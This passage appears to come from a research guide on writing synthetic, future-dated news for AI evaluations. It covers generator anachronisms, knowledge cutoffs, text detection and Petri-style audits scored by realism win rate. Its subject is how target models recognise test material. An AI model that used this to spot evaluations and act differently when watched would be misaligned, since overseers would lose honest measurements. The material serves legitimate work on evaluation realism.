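Both stages rely on the model's self-reported knowledge, which is a weak point. Project 2025 began in 2022, according to the researchers' list of true claims, so GPT-4o-mini's training data could have covered it. Yet the model's self-report indicated no reliable knowledge of the project.

Guo and colleagues repeated the second stage with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 240 false claims used in the main experiment. Gemini's training data run to January 2025, which covers the 2024 events, but it still reported no basis for judging 105 of the claims, close to GPT-4o-mini's 108. GPT-4o had made these claims up, so they could not have been in either model's training data. A model may therefore have no basis for judging an added claim even if its training data included a lot about the event.

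In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered as a series of simulated US adults, rating how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. It rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones when it had general knowledge with which to judge the false ones, but only 0.28 points higher when it had no basis for judging them.

That changed when the researchers described the common persuasion techniques to the model and told it that true claims use them too. The gap for claims with no basis rose to 1.66 points. The wording of the false claims evidently contained clues that the model hadn't been using. The clues were there partly because most of the prompts had supplied the techniques, while the true claims were mostly dry facts about dates, places and numbers. An evaluator who adds a claim to a real article should make it as dull as the sentences around it. In the tram story, that might be a sentence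 about a late delivery of rails.

### When the altered article contradicts another source

A target model given several documents may find the altered fact in one and a different version in another. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) studied how models choose between such conflicting sources. They used 413 pairs of real news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable website, covering the same subject within five days of each other. Llama 3.3 70B picked a person mentioned in both articles and added a trivial detail about them to each, such as the colour of a shirt, in that article's style. The two details contradicted each other.

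The researchers told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources and asked about the detail. Llama 3.3 70B failed to give the Reuters version 43% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24%. Gemini declined to answer in 22% of cases, so it gave the wrong version in about 2%. In one case it noted that Colin Powell wore a yellow shirt in one article and a pink one in the other, and called Reuters more trustworthy, but declined to answer.

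Ahdritz and Kleiman ran a similar test on documents that GPT-4o wrote about 600 invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to Reddit, 4chan and fan fiction. In each contradictory pair, the two documents gave slightly different numbers for the same fact, such as an agency's budget. The three models failed less often on this test, at 32%, 20% and 9% on average. The researchers think this is because two news articles resemble each other more than a newspaper report resembles a forum post.

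Models were far less likely to reject an unreliable source when it was the only relevant one. Given a single document in the style of 4chan, fan fiction or an anonymous manifesto, and told to ignore unreliable sources, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini repeated its figure 96% to 100% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37% to 71% of the time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current target model may reject such documents more often. Still, the target will probably use a lone altered article, and a contradiction is more likely to make it evaluate where each version came from. An evaluator who changes the cost of the tram extension should therefore change it in every document that the target can reach.

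As with the forecasts, a model can use a fact without treating it as true. When asked to summarise its information about an invented agency, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

The models also sometimes suspected that the test facts were fictional. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that the models might react the same way to real information from after their cutoffs. Evaluators using altered news could measure how often a model wrongly suspects real news by giving it the original article in half of the runs.

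## Errors that come from the generator's outdated knowledge

A journalist's article, even after an evaluator has altered it, is based on facts that were current when it was published, but a generator takes its facts from its training data. If that data ends in 2025 and the prompt asks for a story from March 2028, the generator has no information about the years in between. It tends to describe the world as it was in the training data, which produces anachronisms that improving the style won't remove.

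### Kinds of anachronism

Outdated office-holders are the best-documented of these errors. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) tested six open models on who headed governments, coached teams, chaired organisations and owned companies in given years up to 2026. The models' cutoffs ran from September 2022 to June 2024. Some wrong answers named a former holder of the post, and others named someone who had never held it. A model can also name someone who left the post well before its cutoff. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left the club in December 2020.

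No known study counts the other kinds of outdated information in generated news, so the following points are inferences. Product names, including those of language models, can go out of date within months. Prices change more slowly. At 3% inflation, a price the generator learned in mid-2024 would be about 10% too low by March 2028, which few readers would notice. Running totals, such as a national debt or a company's number of rocket launches, can be wrong by a much larger percentage.

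A generator may also keep a story going after it should have ended. A lawsuit that was awaiting a verdict in the training data may still be awaiting one in an article dated 2028. Missing events are the hardest errors to find, because no single word in the article is wrong. A report on air travel dated late 2020 that didn't mention the pandemic would have been strange even if every sentence in it was true.

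### An annotated example

The first column below contains an invented article dated Thursday 16 March 2028. A generator whose knowledge stops at the end of 2024 could plausibly write every line of it.

| Line of the article | What is wrong | Which target could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fed holds rates as inflation persists | Nothing | – |
| The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged on Wednesday, its chair, Jerome Powell, said. | Office-holder: Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026 | One that can work out when a term that began in 2022 would end |
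| Officials expect inflation to return to 2% in 2026. | Ended story: the forecast is for a year that has passed | Any target, from the article's own date |
| Powell blamed shortages dating from the pandemic. | Missing event: the US tariffs of 2025 | One trained on news from 2025 |
| The decision adds to the cost of a federal debt of $36 trillion. | Total: the debt passed $38 trillion in October 2025 | One trained on news from late 2025, or one that projects the trend |
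| Shares in US Steel rose as investors awaited a ruling on its sale to Nippon Steel. | Ended story: the sale went through in June 2025 | One trained on news from mid-2025 |
| Technology shares fell after OpenAI reported weak demand for GPT-4o, its newest model. | Product: OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 | One trained on news from mid-2025 |

The article also doesn't mention the presidential election, although the parties would be choosing their candidates in March 2028. A target could detect this omission without any news from after its cutoff, because the law fixes the election date.

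### Where a generator's knowledge really ends

A generator's knowledge becomes thin well before its stated cutoff, so checking only what happened after that date would miss some of these errors.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, were early to measure this. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and collected the version of each page from every month between April 2016 and April 2023. For each month, they measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every page, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. A model should find the version that it read most often the most predictable, so they defined

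effective cutoff = the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity.

For models trained on the Pile, a collection of text, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the collection's copy of Wikipedia. The lowest point for RedPajama, an open model, was mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from crawls of the web, and even a recent crawl contains many old copies of pages. The software that developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or a few edits, so old copies of a page far outnumbered the up-to-date one.

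Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this method can miss the true end of the training data by years. That error matters if the aim is to find the last date in the data. But an evaluator wants to know which version of the world a generator will describe by default, and the version most common in its training data is probably a better guide to that than the last date. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't provide.

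*LLMLagBench*, which put the end of GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ten months before its declared cutoff, tests a model using only its answers to questions. The 1,713 questions cover news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, and nobody could have answered them reliably before the events happened. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and an algorithm looks for dates when the average score drops abruptly.

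xAI's Grok-4 had an average score of 1.67 until 18 November 2024. Its score then fell in two steps, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. The timing of the drop matches xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024. The cutoff given in Grok-4's own output was November 2023 (October 2023 in a table in the same paper), about a year too early.

Other models had a long period of partial knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its declared cutoff of January 2025 roughly matches the second drop but gives no sign of the first. *LLMLagBench* suggests that this pattern may come from separate stages of training. However, its results table shows a drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023 for at least 11 models from nine developers, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training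 in the same week. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web text they all use may cover later events less fully.

A test that Glockner and colleagues ran while preparing NeoQA slightly supports the second explanation. They gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes from a different source, and its accuracy fell sharply on quizzes from around March 2023, though its stated cutoff was December 2023. They suspect that knowledge from some sources stops earlier than the stated date. The test covered only one model, but under either explanation, an evaluator should also check facts from the last year or two before the generator's cutoff.

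### What a date in the prompt changes

Experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that naming the year in a prompt, such as 2028 for a story from that year, often doesn't shift the generator's whole sense of the present. The year implied by a model's verb tenses (its grammatical year) can stay the same when the year it states changes. The researchers measured the stated year by averaging the model's answers to ten prompts that asked for the current year in different ways.

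These two years come from different stages of training. At the end of pretraining, OLMo2-1B, a small open model, already had a grammatical year of 2023, close to the end of its data. Its stated years at that point averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years between prompts. After fine-tuning, it stated 2023 for every prompt. The researchers could change either year by editing the model's weights, with almost no effect on the other.

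A prompt may be able to move the grammatical year to the target for a story set in 2028, even though prompts did so only 1.7% of the time overall. The 351 target years ran from 1900 to 2250, but the grammatical year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so prompts for years outside that range, such as 2223, all failed. Of the eight target years that the paper lists separately, only 2029 worked. With a target of 2041, the grammatical year moved to 2024, and with 2058 it moved to 2030.

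Bigger models weren't consistently better. Among nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, Qwen3.5-27B had the best result, with a grammatical year that matched the prompt for 53% of target years. The rate was 36% for Qwen3.5-2B but only 1% for the larger Qwen3.5-9B, even though the 9B model's stated year was always correct.

Nobody has tested whether this carries over to whole articles. If it does, a generator could put the right date at the top and then write that officials "expect" something in 2026, as in the example. A script that flags sentences pairing a verb about the future with a date earlier than the article's own would catch many of these errors.

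### Why an instruction does not supply the missing years

Most of the evidence on more detailed instructions comes from researchers who wanted models to respond as if the date were earlier, so that they could test forecasting on events whose outcomes the models had already learned.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For 201 of the questions, the outcome came before every model's cutoff, and for 276 it came after. The researchers told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023. They measured the forecasts with the Brier score,

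Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about the same on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap and left 52%.

Human forecasters scored almost the same on the older questions (0.232) as on the newer ones (0.243), so the older questions weren't simply easier. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars appear so often in training data.

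The problem rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. In models trained to reason, 98.8% of the explanations contained no information from after the imposed date, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. A generator's statement that it has accounted for the date is therefore weak evidence that it has.

The 52% isn't a fixed limit. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) had already found that such prompts can work but have clear limitations. A follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), reports that prompts based on recall consistently outperformed direct instructions with three models, especially when the question involved only a consequence of what the model was meant not to know. For style, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples gives a fairly good imitation of period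 prose, but concludes that this is unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism.

None of these studies proves that models can't write convincingly from the future. A model writing as if it were 2023 has to ignore information it has about later events, but a generator writing as if it were 2028 has no such information and instead has to avoid presenting old facts as current. A model could be bad at ignoring an election result but good at working out that a governor's term must have ended.

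Vietnam's local government reform is a closer comparison. On 1 July 2025 the country merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for a large share of addresses. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had information about the reform. When asked without a date which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 still relied on the old provinces, giving only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised the share of correct answers to as much as 100%, depending on the model.

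The position of the date also mattered. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, when the system prompt contained today's date, 10 of the 12 models that answered without reasoning first still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. For most models, putting the same date in the question worked better. When the models reasoned first and the question began with an "as of" date, seven of eight gave no outdated answers.

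An evaluator should therefore put the date next to the story request and use a generator that reasons before writing. But these models had learned both maps, and the date only helped them choose the new one. A date can't help a generator name an official who took office after its training ended.

### Which errors the target model can catch

Whether an anachronism matters depends on the target as well as the generator. Call the end of the generator's knowledge G, the end of the target's knowledge T, and the date on which a fact changed c. The generator gets the fact wrong because it changed after G. The target can recognise the error from memory only if it changed by T, so the dangerous changes are those for which

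G < c ≤ T.

In the example, G is the end of 2024 and the sale of US Steel went through in June 2025. A target with a cutoff of March 2025 can't have been trained on news of the completed sale, but one with a cutoff of June 2026 probably was. If the target's knowledge ends before the generator's, no date satisfies the condition and most of the generator's outdated facts will pass.

The 2025 Club World Cup shows the same problem with real models. Chelsea won the final on 13 July 2025, and *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) lists events from that month as unknown to older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The next tournament is in 2029, so a story set in March 2028 should still call Chelsea the holders. If it named another club, these older models could not detect the error, but a model trained on news from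 2026 could.

The rule has exceptions. A target can reject the forecast for 2026 by reading the date at the top of the article, and it can infer from information available in 2022 that Powell's term has ended. It can also look up facts if it has a search tool. Because G and T are the effective cutoffs, two models with the same stated cutoff may still have different knowledge.

Evaluators mostly want to test the newest model, sometimes before its release, so the generator is likely to be older than the target. The same articles can therefore pass with last year's model and fail with this year's. Testing on an older model is useful for studying how doubt grows with distance from the cutoff, but it will understate how many of the generator's errors a newer target would catch.

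A target older than the generator may doubt correct recent facts because they are unfamiliar, as Gemini 3 did with the mention of GPT-5. It would also doubt real news for this reason, which would raise its false-alarm rate.

### Bringing the generator up to date

The simplest remedy is to use a generator with a later cutoff, which shortens the period between G and T. If the target model writes the news itself, the two cutoffs are identical. Some errors can still occur because a model can fail to use information from its training data, as happened with the Vietnamese addresses. The articles may also be unusually predictable to the target model because it wrote them.

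The evaluator can instead search for current facts and put them in the generator's prompt, after filtering out outdated results. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages often led models to give older facts even when they had learned newer ones. When Phan and Nguyen gave models old and new passages together, small models that didn't know of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that knew of it. Those five also differed in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not fully explain the gap. Still, a generator, like the small models, doesn't know about anything that happened after its training.

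If the prompt has to include both old and new documents, it can explain how to choose between them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a prompt that labels each document with its date where known, specifies the year the answer should apply to, and requests the latest value that still holds in that year. For a story set in 2028, that last condition has to exclude facts that will expire before then. For example, if the latest documents are from October 2026, they may correctly name a governor whose term ends in 2027.

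A checked list of dated facts deals with this directly. For the invented central bank, part of it might look like this:

| Subject | Fact in October 2026 | Safe until | What the March 2028 story uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | In office since 2022 | June 2027, when the term ends | An invented successor, the same in every story |
| Interest rate | 4% | The next decision | The projected rate |
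| Trade dispute | Settled in 2025 | No limit | The past tense, if it comes up at all |
| A company's newest phone | This year's model | The next launch | "Its latest phone", without a model number |

A person has to check the second column against current sources. A script can then flag any article that uses a fact after its expiry date. Events between now and 2028 have to come from schedules and trends, or from invention. Neither model's training data can cover these events, so an unexpected choice about them is at worst implausible.

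Evaluators can't rely on the generator to identify which of its facts are outdated. Elbadry and colleagues found that measures of a model's uncertainty detected outdated facts at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57. A classifier that used the models' internal activations reached 0.83 to 0.95, but evaluators can't run one on a commercial generator.

It is better to test both models on each fact on the list. *FutureBench* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicts between their knowledge and a supplied text, similarly tests a model on each question without the text first, because dates alone don't establish what the model has learned. In an invented example, the target gets 33 of 40 facts right, the generator gets 24 right, and 22 facts are right for both. The 11 facts that only the target gets right are the most likely to expose the article, so they should go into the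 generator's prompt first.

Missing events need a separate check, because a list of facts only covers subjects that someone has thought of. The evaluator can read ten recent articles on the story's subject and note which events they mention as background. If seven of ten reports on US inflation mention the tariffs, a synthetic report set soon afterwards that omits them is missing relevant background. By 2028, journalists may have stopped mentioning the tariffs and started mentioning an event from 2027 that nobody can look up yet.

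## Headlines against full articles: how length affects detection

The more facts a synthetic text states, the more chances the generator has to get one wrong. A headline about an interest rate might name the bank and give one figure, while an article also needs a governor, a vote, last year's rate and the date of the next meeting. A single headline is therefore less likely than a single article to contain an error that reveals it as synthetic, but it gives the target model much less reason to believe that the year is 2028. Using many headlines can also remove this advantage, because twenty of them can state more facts than one article.

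### The exposure formula

Suppose the target model can check n details in a text, and each one gives the text away with probability p, independently of the others. The text survives only if every detail does, so

probability of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses an invented p of 5%.

| Form | Checkable details | Probability of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One headline | 2 | 10% |
| A brief of three or four sentences | 5 | 23% |
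| One article | 20 | 64% |
| Twenty headlines | 40 | 87% |

To make the article as safe as the headline, the evaluator would have to reduce p from 5% to about 0.5%.

Errors in these details are rarely independent, however. A generator that describes 2028 as if it were 2024 will probably get the central banker, the newest phone and the trade dispute wrong together. The errors then cluster in some articles, so fewer than 64% of the articles contain one. If all 20 details were always right or wrong together, only 5% would contain one.

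*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) makes a similar correction for neighbouring tokens, which also depend on each other. In its simulation, 200 tokens provide as much evidence as about 108 independent ones. If the same ratio held for details, 20 details would count as about 11, and the probability of exposure would be 43%.

However, longer texts can be easier to detect because they contain more details that might contradict each other. Two details form only one pair that can conflict, while 20 details form 190. In NeoQA's restaurant story, each date was plausible on its own, but the dates conflicted with each other.

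The value of p also depends on the reader. If a target model has no information about a detail and no grounds to find it implausible, it can't use that detail to reject the text, and adding more such details won't make detection more likely.

### People reading generated news

Early tests suggest that people could barely distinguish short news articles generated by the largest version of GPT-3 from human-written ones. In 2020, OpenAI asked people in the US to say whether articles of about 200 words were human-written or generated. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% for the largest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

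OpenAI then repeated the test with longer articles, using 12 Reuters stories and generated ones of about 500 words. Participants' accuracy on the largest model's articles was again 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 57%. The extra text might have helped by a few points, but far less than the formula predicts for a reader who can check the facts, probably because the participants had little to check them against.

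Readers find more when they know what to look for. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, trained crowd workers to mark problems in news paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens, without telling them which paragraphs a model had written. Their scheme, called Scarecrow, has ten categories:

- **Language errors:** bad grammar or usage, straying from the prompt, repetition, self-contradiction and incoherence.
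- **Factual errors:** wrong sums, facts the reader knows to be false and breaches of common sense.
- **Reader issues:** technical jargon and claims that the reader would have to look up, which the scheme calls "Needs Google".

The workers marked over 41,000 passages in 13,000 readings, or about three per reading. Categories such as repetition and self-contradiction hardly apply to a headline, which has little room for either. A headline can still contain a false fact, as in the paper's example of "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau".

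Larger models made fewer factual and common-sense errors, but GPT-3 was no better at arithmetic than the smaller models. Human-written paragraphs had the most jargon and the most claims that readers would have to look up. A synthetic article that leaves out everything unverifiable therefore differs from real news, even though, by the formula, each omission makes it less likely to be detected.

More recent studies disagree about how well people detect machine-written news, partly because they tested different people. Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who rated news fragments separately on whether a human or a machine wrote them and whether they were true. Machine-written and human-written fragments got almost the same authorship ratings. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if participants saw the two kinds in proportion, only around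 46 judgements were of human-written ones. That is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The study also included no generator newer than GPT-4o.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) used 30 human-written and 30 generated articles, paired by title and subtitle. People who rarely used language models did about as well as chance at telling them apart, while five frequent users were highly accurate. An evaluator who wants a person to check synthetic articles should therefore choose someone who reads a lot of generated text.

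The reviewer should also work in short sessions. In the study by Loth and colleagues, participants' accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake.

### Human checks have false alarms too

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested how search agents cope with bad sources by replacing their search results with synthetic documents of about 100 words. They used Google's Gemma 4 31B to write factual documents from supplied evidence and false ones with severe errors. One false document describes Debussy as a 17th-century composer who wrote only for the harpsichord.

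Three annotators then checked a sample of 50 documents, with the supporting evidence beside them, and made 100 judgements in all.

| Intended type of document | Judged factual | Judged non-factual |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 56 | 13 |
| Non-factual | 1 | 30 |

The annotators caught 97% of the false documents but also rejected 19% (13) of the supposedly factual ones. Some of those rejections may be correct, because Gemma could have added errors, and Rousseau and colleagues note that some documents may be only partly right. The annotators agreed 81% of the time, so at least some of the rejections depended on the annotator.

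False alarms should become more common with length for the same reason that detection does. If reviewers pass a 100-word factual document 81% of the time, the formula predicts that they would pass a 400-word one only 43% of the time. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, and it assumes that reviewers read every line equally carefully. But evaluators who have people check long articles should include real ones of the same length, because otherwise they may spend days correcting facts that were already right.

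### Classifiers at different lengths

Statistical detectors classify whether a person or a model wrote a text. They are more accurate on longer texts because they average a weak signal over many tokens, so one wrong fact has little effect on the result.

Janga and Zhan measured this with human-written Wikipedia passages, news and product reviews, and with passages that two small open models wrote on the same topics. They cut every passage to its first 10 to 200 tokens and set a separate threshold for each length, aiming to flag 5% of the human passages. The table shows the share of machine passages caught by Binoculars and by a log-likelihood detector, which amounts to a perplexity threshold based on GPT-2.

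| Tokens | Binoculars | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At ten tokens, the length of a short headline, the log-likelihood detector flags machine passages no more often than human ones. The researchers estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words, to catch 80% of machine passages. A short news brief is only 200 tokens long.

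The jump for Binoculars between 100 and 200 tokens comes partly from a change in the mix of texts. Few of the news articles reached 200 tokens, so the set at that length is almost entirely encyclopedia entries and reviews, and Binoculars is very good at detecting generated reviews. With equal shares of the three kinds of text, its figure would be about 54%.

Binoculars detected 13.5% of machine-written news passages at 50 tokens and 42.3% at 200. The thresholds came from all three kinds of text together, and there were only 26 human-written news passages to test at 200 tokens, so the false-alarm rate for news at that length is very uncertain.

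Studies of other kinds of text also find that short texts are harder for detectors. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut student essays from about 300 words to 50, and every detector got worse. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) found the same with essays limited to 64 words. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the machine-written texts that detectors missed averaged 177 words, and those they caught averaged 243. The most common length among the missed texts was 14 words.

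Short texts can still be detected. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each text length, using scientific writing. At 50 characters, about the length of an eight-word headline, the classifiers ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one 82% to 88% of the time. At 400 characters, they were almost perfect. Unlike these classifiers, a target model reading a headline usually hasn't been trained to detect machine text using examples of the same kind and length.

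### A threshold from articles fails on headlines

A detector's threshold has to match the length of the text. Janga and Zhan set each detector's threshold so that it should wrongly flag 5% of human-written 200-token passages, then applied it to ten-token passages. Binoculars flagged 29% of the human-written ten-token passages, and the log-likelihood detector flagged 1%.

An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so more short human texts land beyond the threshold by chance. If the average score itself doesn't change with length, the false-alarm rate should be

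1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, n is the new length, Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value, and z is 1.645 for a 5% rate. For n₀ = 200 and n = 10, this gives 36%, fairly close to the 29% for Binoculars. The log-likelihood score does change with length, because short texts tend to have higher perplexity. They therefore look more human to that detector, which flags fewer of them.

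*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, found a similar problem with 50-word excerpts. At the default threshold, a detector flagged 26.9% of the human-written excerpts as machine-generated. With thresholds matched to the length, it flagged 1.5% of them and still caught 79.4% of the machine-generated excerpts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

Length can matter less than whether a detector was trained on the generator's output. In *Crafting Tomorrow's Headlines*, Üyük, Rovó and colleagues (2024) built a collection of human-written and generated news in English, Turkish, Hungarian and Persian. Despite the title, the news isn't set in the future. They trained five classifiers on articles from two small models and tested them on articles from those models and others, including GPT-4.

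The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00 on the familiar generators, but 0.34 to 0.45 on English articles by GPT-4. Putting every article in the same class would score 0.33. Scores were about as low in Turkish, and in Hungarian for all but one classifier. These were full articles, so the length of the text didn't help the classifiers recognise an unfamiliar style.

Persian was the exception, with scores of 0.82 to 0.99 on GPT-4's articles. Üyük and colleagues suggest that the shorter Persian texts may be the reason, although the other studies suggest that shorter texts are harder to detect. The generated Persian articles may have differed in length from the human ones, which would have let the classifiers use length itself as a clue. Synthetic articles should therefore have the same spread of lengths as the real articles they are compared with.

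### Current models recognise generated articles

Because the target model is itself a language model, the most relevant results come from tests that use language models as detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged the prose of one of 9,687 human documents in English as machine-written. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

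The documents averaged 751 words, so these results apply to articles. A headline gives a model far less text to judge. An evaluator should assume that a current target model can detect that an article is machine-written, even if a model from two years ago did not.

Recent news was a little harder. In a set of 1,000 articles published after the models' release, Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled some as human, and the models flagged 0.5% to 5% of those as machine-written. Some of these flags may be correct. In Zhang and Stadie's test, by comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 called 68% of real news passages fabricated. The studies used different models and articles, but the large gap suggests that current models judge authorship much better than they judge whether an unfamiliar event happened.

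When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, three of the strongest models changed at most four of their authorship verdicts about prose or ideas, no more than when the same prompt was rerun. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about ideas, 29 of them towards machine authorship. These models came out in 2026, so the test doesn't show how they would judge documents with a future year such as 2028.

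A target model can recognise that a language model wrote a text and still treat the event as real, since newsrooms use language models too. But if an article's byline names a human reporter, the target can notice the contradiction. Headlines usually have no byline, so they usually avoid this problem.

### What a headline has to prove

The details that could reveal a text as synthetic are often the ones that indicate its date. Removing them can therefore make the text useless, since a headline such as "Central bank holds rate at 3.25%" could come from almost any year.

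Some short details do better. Consider this invented headline from March 2028:

> World champions Ireland lose to Wales in Six Nations

Ireland have never won the men's Rugby World Cup, and the next tournament is in late 2027, so the headline can only be true after that final. A target trained in 2026 can check that the tournament takes place and that Ireland play Wales every year, but it can't know who wins, so two words in the headline give strong evidence of the date with little risk of detection.

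Results of scheduled events are good for dating a text. The name of a new prime minister also works, but it's riskier because the target model's training data may include that person in another role. A quotation from an invented shopkeeper is safe but gives almost no indication of the year.

No known study measures how much text a target needs before it treats a future date as real. An evaluator could test this by giving the same target, in separate runs, a headline, a brief and an article about one event. In each run, they would record whether the target expresses doubt about the news and whether it uses the new date in a task that doesn't ask about it. If the brief works as well as the article, the article's 15 extra details only add to the risk of detection.

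### Sets of headlines

Several headlines can provide evidence that a single headline lacks, but each one adds a risk of detection. If each of twenty headlines independently has a 90% chance of passing as real, all twenty will pass only about 12% of the time. The target model may disregard one odd headline, so detecting one fake doesn't always expose the whole set, but an obvious error could still make the model examine the rest more closely.

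Twenty headlines are harder to identify as machine-written by style alone than an article of the same total length. Janga and Zhan's fitted figures for the log-likelihood detector imply that averaging its scores over twenty independent ten-token texts would catch about 7% of machine-written sets, compared with 31% of continuous 200-token passages. The early words of a text carry little of the signal this detector uses, and headlines are too short to go beyond them.

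A language model reads the headlines together, however, and can notice what they have in common. For example, it may notice an unusual mix of topics, because generators tend to favour certain subjects. Suppose that sport makes up 10% of a newspaper's headlines. A random set of 20 real headlines would contain no sport 12% of the time, so its absence is only weak evidence that the set is synthetic. In a set of 60, that would happen only 0.2% of the time.

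Overuse of one topic becomes noticeable sooner. If 5% of a newspaper's headlines are about climate, a random set of 20 would contain six or more about once in 3,000 draws. Real coverage is more clustered than random draws, since a flood or a summit can fill a front page for days. But six climate stories in a real newspaper would then be about the same event, whereas a generator is more likely to produce six unrelated ones.

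Full articles have their own recurring patterns. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write news on the topics of 25 real articles, then asked other models to identify the developer and explain their answers. According to the explanations, Gemini gives invented people the same common names, and Claude tends to end a story on a quotation. Either habit is weak evidence in a single article, but if a farmer, a judge and a goalkeeper share a surname in a set of ten articles, the target model has good evidence that one author invented them all.

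Checking items one at a time can't reveal patterns across a set, such as repeated surnames, topics and closing quotations. The evaluator should also show the target model whole sets, half of them real, and ask which are synthetic. A script can count these repetitions first.

Choosing between headlines and full articles is often easier in a test that uses search. The target might see ten headlines on a results page and open only one or two. The evaluator can write those in full, keep the others as headlines, and be ready to supply an article if the target opens any of the others.

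## Using the tested model as a critic to make test material more realistic

Evaluators could show each draft of their test material to a copy of the target model, ask what looks artificial and revise the text before the test begins. They usually find out whether the material is convincing after they finish writing it. Researchers have tried using the model as a critic on simulated conversations for safety tests, though not on news.

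### Petri and the realism win rate

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that uses one language model to test another. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a scenario and the behaviour to look for. A model called the auditor then writes the target model's system prompt, plays the user, invents tools and makes up the results when the target uses them. Another model scores the transcript.

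Targets can often recognise these simulations. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, ran 50 audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix code that could never pass its tests. They paired each transcript with real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and asked Sonnet 4.5 which of the two was more realistic. It chose the real session about 95% of the time.

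The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test material:

realism win rate = pairs in which the test material looks more realistic / all pairs.

In this experiment it was 4.6%. A judge that can't distinguish the two transcripts has to guess, which gives 50%. A rate far above 50% also suggests that the judge can distinguish them. In one later experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the audit 66% of the time, so it could tell them apart to some extent but had them the wrong way round.

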